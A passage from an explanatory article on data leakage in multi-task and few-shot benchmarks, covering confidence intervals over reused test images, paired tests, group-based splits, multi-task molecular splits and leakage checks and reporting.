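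where s is the standard deviation of accuracy between tasks and T is the number of tasks. The formula assumes independent tasks, but researchers draw them all from the same images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that the result only describes how much the average would vary if someone drew new tasks from exactly the same images. A researcher could make the interval as narrow as desired by drawing more tasks, without collecting a single new picture.

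The textures collection in Meta-Dataset has 840 test images. A task with five classes, each with five support images and 15 query images, uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each image about 70 times on average. Without reuse, the collection has enough images for only eight tasks. Lafargue and colleagues computed confidence intervals with and without reuse for nine collections. The table gives their results for logistic regression on features from CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures from the web.

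| Collection | Test images | Usual interval | Interval without reuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textures | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Omniglot | 13,180 | ±0.49 | ±0.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | ±0.87 | ±0.92 |
| Quick Draw | 7.7 million | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

On average, the intervals without reuse were 3.8 times as wide as those with reuse. (One sentence in the paper inverts this ratio, but its results make the direction clear.) For the largest collections, the intervals without reuse were narrower, because these collections have enough images for far more than 600 separate tasks.

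On textures with reuse, CLIP scored 79.6% and another encoder, DINO, scored 83.3%. The margins of error were about half a point, so DINO looked clearly better. Without reuse, the scores were 84.0% and 86.1% with margins of more than four points, so the difference was too small to show which encoder was better.

Paired tests recover some of the lost precision. Both methods get the same tasks, and the researcher computes an interval for the difference in accuracy on each task. Its variance is

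Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

which is small when both methods find the same tasks hard. In one comparison on Traffic Signs, the correlation between two methods' accuracies was 0.675. If both had a margin of ±1 point, they would need to be two points apart for their intervals not to overlap, but a paired test would detect a difference of 0.8 points.

Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between combinations of encoder and classifier. The usual intervals gave a clear winner in 114 of them, intervals computed without reusing images in 57, and paired tests without reusing images in 94. The paired tests therefore failed to confirm at least 20 of the original 114 conclusions, although the paper reports only 12. With five support images per class, the interval was narrowest with about five query images rather than the customary 15, because smaller tasks use fewer images and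 so more tasks can be drawn. Choosing task sizes this way raised the number of clear results slightly, to 97.

In one comparison on Traffic Signs, the method that was significantly better with the usual intervals was significantly worse in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues suggest that this set of images favours one method while the wider population favours the other. But both tests drew on the same images, so a different mix of tasks may be a simpler explanation. Sampling without reuse until the images run out probably gives large classes more weight. Under this procedure, average accuracy fell by six to nine points on Traffic Signs but changed by less than a point on Omniglot, which has 20 drawings of every character.

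Paired tests also require researchers to publish the tasks and the accuracy on each one. Lafargue and colleagues released both for their own benchmark, but the instructions for the Meta-Dataset leaderboard still call for an average accuracy and a confidence interval over at least 600 tasks.

Even without reuse, the intervals can be too narrow. The eight texture tasks fill 40 class slots from only seven test classes, so we can infer little from the interval about new kinds of texture. The 39,252 traffic-sign images show only about 1,300 physical signs, so by the design-effect formula the true margin is probably wider than ±0.92.

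## Designing a split and checking it

A benchmark whose test tasks were related to its training tasks from the start is much harder to repair than a bug like the missing shuffle setting, which is easy to fix once noticed. The builder should therefore make the main decisions in a fixed order.

1. State the claim. Write down who will use the model, what they will give it, and whether the score should apply to new examples, new tasks or new families.
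2. Record where every task and example came from: the source, the date, the people or devices involved, the template, and any other task that uses the same example.
3. Group whatever shares an origin.
4. Assign whole groups to training, validation or testing.
5. Choose methods, settings and prompts on the validation tasks only.
6. Run the test once.
7. Report the claim, the groups, the result for each group and the checks.

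The builder has to count the groups in the data before picking a split ratio. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) criticises a system that reads distress gestures from a drone and had a reported accuracy above 99%. The data showed only six people, and the developers put a random 10% of the video frames in the test set, so the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. On a rescue mission, the drone will mostly see people who were not in its training data. One person in six is about 17% of the data, so a 10% test set could hardly consist of unseen people. Testing on each person in turn, after training on the other five, would have suited the claim. Varga worked from the published figures and did not rerun the system, so nobody knows how far its accuracy would fall on unseen people.

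Accidental copies should be removed before the split. Doing so cut 4.0% of the samples from *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks. Deliberate copies, such as overlapping windows of a sensor record, should be made after the split. Shamim and colleagues cut each record into long separate chunks, assign whole chunks to training or testing, and only then cut windows inside each chunk. They also compute the scaling of the sensor values from the training chunks alone. Because they assign chunks rather than machines, the test data come from new stretches of a record but not necessarily from new machines.

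### Groups as connected components

Suppose a benchmark has six tasks. A and B come from the same source, B and C share examples, E and F use the same template, and D has no link to any other task. To find the groups, we start with each task in its own group, then go through the links and merge the two groups that each link joins. The result is {A, B, C}, {D} and {E, F}. These groups are called connected components, and two tasks are in the same component exactly when a path of links joins them.

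A and C have nothing in common directly, but they should go on the same side of the split because both overlap with B. If A is in training and C is in the test, B shares examples with C when placed in training and a source with A when placed in the test. The builder could drop B, which would allow A and C to be separated but would leave one fewer task. Otherwise the six tasks form only three independent groups, and a margin of error based on six would be too narrow.

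Often nobody has recorded the links, and the builder has to infer them from similarity. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, link two items x and x′ if

f(x, x′) < τ,

where f is a measure of distance and τ is a threshold. If τ is too high, almost everything ends up in one group, and if it is too low, close relatives end up in different groups. A ready-made grouping can have the same fault. *KinDEL* (2024), a collection of molecules for drug research, considered grouping them by scaffold, which is a molecule's ring structure without its side chains. A million molecules had about 300,000 different scaffolds, and the most common was a plain benzene ring. Such groups separate very little, so *KinDEL* did not use them.

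A finished split can be checked by measuring its leakage rate, the share of test items that belong to the same group as a training item. For *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of discarded computer hardware, this rate is 0.75 if single photographs are split at random and 0 if whole groups are. Splitting by group guarantees the 0, so its value as evidence depends on how well the groups are defined. Each group consists of images that differ from one central image in at most 6 of the 64 bits of an image fingerprint. Two images in neighbouring groups can be closer to each other than either is to its own centre, so similar images can still end up on both sides of the split. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by always putting linked images in the same group, but the chains of links can become very long.

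Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification*, encountered such a chain in data that link about 170,000 recordings by which ones borrow sounds from which. When they split the links at random, 54% of the recordings in the test set also appeared in the training or validation data. Splitting by connected component would have prevented this, but one component held more than half of all the recordings, largely because thousands of them borrow from the same few old songs. Araz and colleagues broke it up by removing recordings that borrow from several others. This shrank the collection by 23% and made the benchmark less informative about recordings of that kind. They also kept some descendants of the removed recordings, so they call their method leakage-aware rather than leakage-free.

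Lavertu and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy. They divide a large component where its links are sparse, assign the pieces separately, and delete any training item that still has a direct link to a test item. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of fraudulent web pages, deletes test items instead. Many such pages are built from the same ready-made kits, but the kit behind a page is usually unknown, so *PhreshPhish* removes test pages that closely resemble a training page. If criminals keep using the old kits, though, the remaining test pages may be harder to classify than those a filter will process in practice.

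### Splitting many tasks at once

Keeping all of a molecule's results on one side of the split can leave one drug assay with most of its data in the training set and another with almost none.

Simm, Humbeck and colleagues, in *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, measured this drawback on data from four drug companies and a public database. They divided the molecules into five parts, either at random or by keeping similar molecules together. One method, sphere exclusion, goes through the molecules in random order, adding each to the cluster with the nearest centre if it is close enough and otherwise making it the centre of a new cluster. Another method groups molecules by a simplified scaffold with about three rings. The table shows the share of tasks that had fewer than five molecules in at least one of the five parts.

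| Molecules in the task | Random | Sphere exclusion | Scaffolds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 99 | 67% | 95% | 96% |
| 100 to 999 | 18% | 37% | 46% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 5% | 11% | 10% |

A task with fewer than 25 molecules cannot have five in every part under any method, so the first row partly reflects the size of the tasks. The middle row shows that the proportion of active molecules varied noticeably between parts for 5% of tasks with the random split and 64% with scaffolds. Simm and colleagues consider all the methods suitable for tasks with more than about 1,000 molecules. They chose scaffolds for a joint project of ten companies because each company can use a shared formula to compute a molecule's part from its scaffold alone. The same molecule then lands in the same part at every company, and no company has to reveal its data.

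Luukkonen, Meijer and colleagues also kept the proportions even in *Large-Scale Modeling of Sparse Protein Kinase Activity Data*. Their dataset had about 83,000 molecules and 198 kinases, a type of protein that many cancer drugs act on, with results for only 1.3% of the possible pairs. Their first algorithm sorts the kinases from most data to least and draws a random 80–10–10 split for each. If a molecule gets conflicting assignments, the algorithm uses the one from the kinase with the least data. For example, a molecule assigned to training for a kinase with 5,000 results and to test for one with 200 goes into the test set for both, because moving one molecule hardly changes the split of 5,000.

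The other algorithm first clusters similar molecules. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints, to distribute whole clusters so that the parts are dissimilar and every kinase stays close to 80–10–10. The best model's median R², the share of the variation in activity that its predictions explain, was 0.61 with the first algorithm and 0.23 with the second. The difference comes from how closely the test molecules resemble the training ones, since neither split had the same molecule on both sides. A chemist making small changes to known drugs may get an R² of nearly 0.61, while one looking for new types of molecule should expect something closer to 0.23.

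Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, state the general problem. They look for the assignment π of items to parts that minimises

L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′) · [π(x) ≠ π(x′)],

on condition that each part has roughly its intended size and, where needed, its share of each class. The sum runs over all pairs of items, sim is their similarity, and the bracket is 1 if the two are in different parts and 0 otherwise. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their program therefore forms clusters first and finds a good assignment of the clusters. On a set of toxicity data, more than about 150 clusters brought no further improvement.

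A strict split loses the most data when each example has two ingredients, such as a drug and a protein, and both must be new in the test. Any example that pairs a training drug with a test protein, or the reverse, must be discarded. Suppose measurements cover the pairs evenly, and 80% of the drugs and 80% of the proteins go to training. Then 64% of the measurements remain for training and 4% for testing, and 32% are lost. Holding out only the proteins or only the drugs saves data, and *Information leakage in enzyme-substrate prediction* finds that it reduces leakage on the held-out side. Joeres and colleagues also warn that a strict split gives too pessimistic a score if the model will be used on data similar to its training data.

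### Five ways to split

| Split by | Suits a claim about | What can still leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | More examples of the same tasks from the same sources | Near-copies, and examples from the same person or device |
| Source | A new laboratory, website or person | Material that several sources share |
| Time | Later data for known tasks | Old items that reappear, and tasks with different cut-off dates |
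| Template | The same skill in a new layout | The same content in other words |
| Family | New kinds of task | Families with different names that need the same solution |

Source splits can leak through public data because studies often reuse one another's samples. *bioLeak* (2026), a program for checking biomedical models, therefore looks for duplicates even when whole studies are held out. Family splits depend on how the families are defined. According to *Topological deep learning for drug–target interaction, virtual screening, and docking scoring*, two proteins with very different sequences can have almost identical pockets where a drug binds. A split by sequence would put them in different families, so a model that uses pocket structure could be tested on a pocket almost identical to one in its training data.

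A stricter split does not always lower the score much. *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset with a Machine-Learning Layer* describes a model that predicts where a certain chemical group attaches to proteins. Its AUC was 0.913 with a random split, 0.897 when whole proteins were held out, 0.906 when clusters of similar sequences were held out, and 0.903 on average when each of seven source studies was left out in turn. Each of the stricter splits blocks a different kind of leakage. For example, the clusters consist of short stretches of sequence, so stretches of one protein can still appear in both the training and test sets. Three small drops are therefore better evidence against leakage than any one alone.

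### Test tasks that are related to training, but not too closely

If test tasks have nothing in common with the training tasks, the score will not improve however well the model learns. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both this error and the more familiar one of too much overlap. Their benchmark tests AI agents that write notes while doing office tasks and use the notes in later tasks. Each of its 24 task groups simulates one business system and has five training tasks and five test tasks.

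The tasks depend on small company-specific rules, such as when invoices expire, so a model cannot know them beforehand. Each training task involves some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. For example, a test task may need a rule about priority customers and one about a blacklist, even though no training task involved both. This split supports a claim about new tasks from a known family, since training and test tasks use the same business system.

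Before accepting a group, Zhou and colleagues had a trial agent attempt it. The agent had to score roughly 40–60% on the test tasks without training, gain about 10 to 30 points from studying the training tasks with their answers, and stay below 80%. The minimum gain excludes groups in which nothing can transfer, but it also means that the benchmark was selected to show a gain. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, whose score in the final results rose from 49.4% to 64.5%, within all three limits. Because the groups were selected to produce such a result, it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 learns. Claude Opus 4.8, which rose from 50.6% to 67.1%, was not used in the selection, so its gain is better evidence, though it was still tested on groups chosen because studying the training tasks helped the trial agent.

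GPT-5.5 gained 6.4 points from training tasks without any answers or scores, so part of its improvement probably came from getting to know the business system rather than from learning the rules. When agents studied worked answers from a different kind of business, their scores fell in five of six combinations. This is consistent with the useful knowledge being specific to each kind of business, but each kind had only five test tasks.

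Zhou and colleagues also checked that the test was possible. People working with GPT-5.5 scored 91.6% when they had the training tasks' answers, notes and grading programs, so this material contains nearly everything the test requires. The agents never saw the notes or grading programs, so the highest score they could reach may be lower. In a group of tasks about clinical decisions, there was little to learn from training because the medical protocol shown during the test already contained most of the rules. The agent GLM-5.2 scored 64.3% on this group without training and 58.9% with it. One of its own notes gave a fixed time for a follow-up, which was wrong for a patient with more urgent symptoms.

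### Checks before and after the test

| Check | Leak it can detect | Result on a clean benchmark | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the support set | Tasks that the model knows or can recognise from the query | Close to guessing | A model that uses the examples only to recognise a known task |
| Blank the instruction | A scene or format that gives away the task | No better than choosing among the tasks possible in that scene | A blank may confuse the model for other reasons |
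| Give a wrong task identifier | Solutions stored under the identifier | No change, if examples or an instruction define the task | Uninformative if the identifier is the only thing that defines the task |
| Always answer with the majority class | Uneven classes that flatter every model | Well below the model's score | All other faults |
| Train a model on identifiers alone | Answers that depend on the source, person or dataset | No better than the majority class | Cues inside the text or image |
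| Copy the answer of the nearest training example | Near-copies and related items | Close to the majority class | Related items that the similarity measure misses |
| Test on a control benchmark | Gains limited to one benchmark | A similar gain | A control that is too hard, or has the same leak |
| Test on fresh tasks | Contamination and repeated selection | A similar score at equal difficulty | Fresh tasks from the old templates |

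An identifier-only model can be very simple. Joeres and colleagues describe research on whether protein mutations are harmful. If mutations of the same protein are on both sides of the split, a model can do extremely well by answering "harmful" whenever most of that protein's training mutations were harmful. It needs only the protein's name, and it fails on proteins about which little is known. A builder can train such a model to measure how much of the score is available without understanding mutations.

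It helps to look at the whole range of similarities between test items and their nearest training examples, not only the average. Lavertu and colleagues record how similar each test sequence is to its closest relative in training. If a model is accurate only on test items with close relatives, its average accuracy will not hold for unfamiliar ones.

### An invented benchmark

Suppose a company wants a model that can sort customer messages into four categories after seeing eight labelled examples. The claim is that it will work for new kinds of message from new clients. The builder collects 60 tasks with 100 query messages each. The tasks form 26 groups by source and template: one of 18 tasks from a single review site, five of four tasks, two of two tasks, and 18 single tasks. A search for near-copies then finds that the two groups of two tasks contain the same messages under different dataset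 names, so the builder merges them, leaving 25 groups.

The builder puts each group of related tasks entirely in training or entirely in test. If the builder instead drew 12 test tasks at random and trained on the rest, about 70% of the test tasks would have a related task in training.

| Part | Tasks | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, including the review site | 36 | 10 |
| Validation | 8 | 5 |
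| Test | 16 | 10 |

On the validation tasks, always predicting the majority class scores 40% and the model scores 66%. Without the eight examples the model still scores 58%, because category names such as "refund" and "late delivery" reveal the task. Clients would supply such names too, so this is not a leak for their purposes. But the claim was that the model learns from examples, and the examples add only 8 points. The builder replaces the names with letters that change meaning from task to task. The model now scores 41% without examples and 61% with them, so the examples add 20 points.

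The builder then runs the test once. The average over the ten test groups is 60%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between groups. The standard error is 12/√10 = 3.8 points, so the 95% margin for ten groups is about 9 points. Treating the 1,600 messages as independent would have given a margin of 2.4 points. If having a relative in training raises a task's score by 17 points, the average on the random split would have been 60 + 0.7 × 17, or about 72%.

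A year later, ten fresh groups give 57%, with the same spread. The drop of 3 points has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is consistent with either no inflation or 10 points of it. The builder would need many more groups, not more messages, to distinguish between these.

### What to report

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveys reviews from 17 scientific fields and counts 294 papers affected by leakage. It sorts the faults into eight types under three headings. The examples in the last column apply these headings to multi-task benchmarks.

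| Heading | Types | Multi-task example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and test data are not cleanly separate | No test set; preparing both sets together; choosing features on both sets; duplicates | A molecule in training for one assay and in the test for another |
| The model has information it should not have | Illegitimate features | A fixed number for each class |
| The test data do not match the claim | Training data from after the test period; related training and test items; an unrepresentative sample | Test tasks from known families, for a claim about new ones |

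None of the eight types covers the case where many research groups choose methods using the same test, so a report has to deal with that separately, for example by giving the number of methods tried.

In the preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions. The answers must explain why the training and test data are separate, why each feature is legitimate and why the test data match the claim. They tried the sheets on research that predicts civil wars. Of 12 papers with complete code and data, four had leaks, and these were the same four that had reported an advantage for complex models over logistic regression. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three of them and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have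 found the errors by reading the papers, but that the info sheets would have exposed each one. However, they already knew what the errors were. A researcher who is unaware of a leak may fill in the sheet wrongly, and readers cannot check the answers without the code and data.

A check for leakage should also allow the answer "unknown". *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time series, marks a split as leaking if there is evidence that both sides share a person, device or recording session. It marks a split as clean only if the documentation rules this out or each series is a separate event or object, and it marks the rest as unknown. A report that lists only the known leaks would make a benchmark with 30 clean tasks, 5 leaking ones and 25 unknown ones look the same as one with 55 clean tasks and 5 leaking ones.

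### Hidden test sets

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that fields adopt the common task framework where they can. In this framework, an independent organiser keeps a secret test set, scores everybody's models on it and publishes the ranking. This stops researchers from accidentally tuning on the test data, which is easy to do when they have the whole dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan caution that the framework can lead a field to focus on a single accuracy figure and neglect everything else.

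A secret test also costs money and requires trust. The organiser has to run other people's models and replace tasks that become known. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, every test sends the tasks to the developer, who must promise not to keep them. Outsiders cannot search the hidden tasks for wrong labels or near-copies of public data. Public code allowed researchers to find the fault in Traffic Signs. The organiser can partly make up for the lack of outside checking by publishing the grouping rules, a few sample tasks and all retired tasks.

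Generating tasks automatically makes them quicker to replace. The pipeline behind *GDPevo* produced 120 new tasks in under two days. They cover other kinds of business, but the same model wrote them to the same plan, so an agent that has learned the patterns in that pipeline's tasks would have an advantage on them too.
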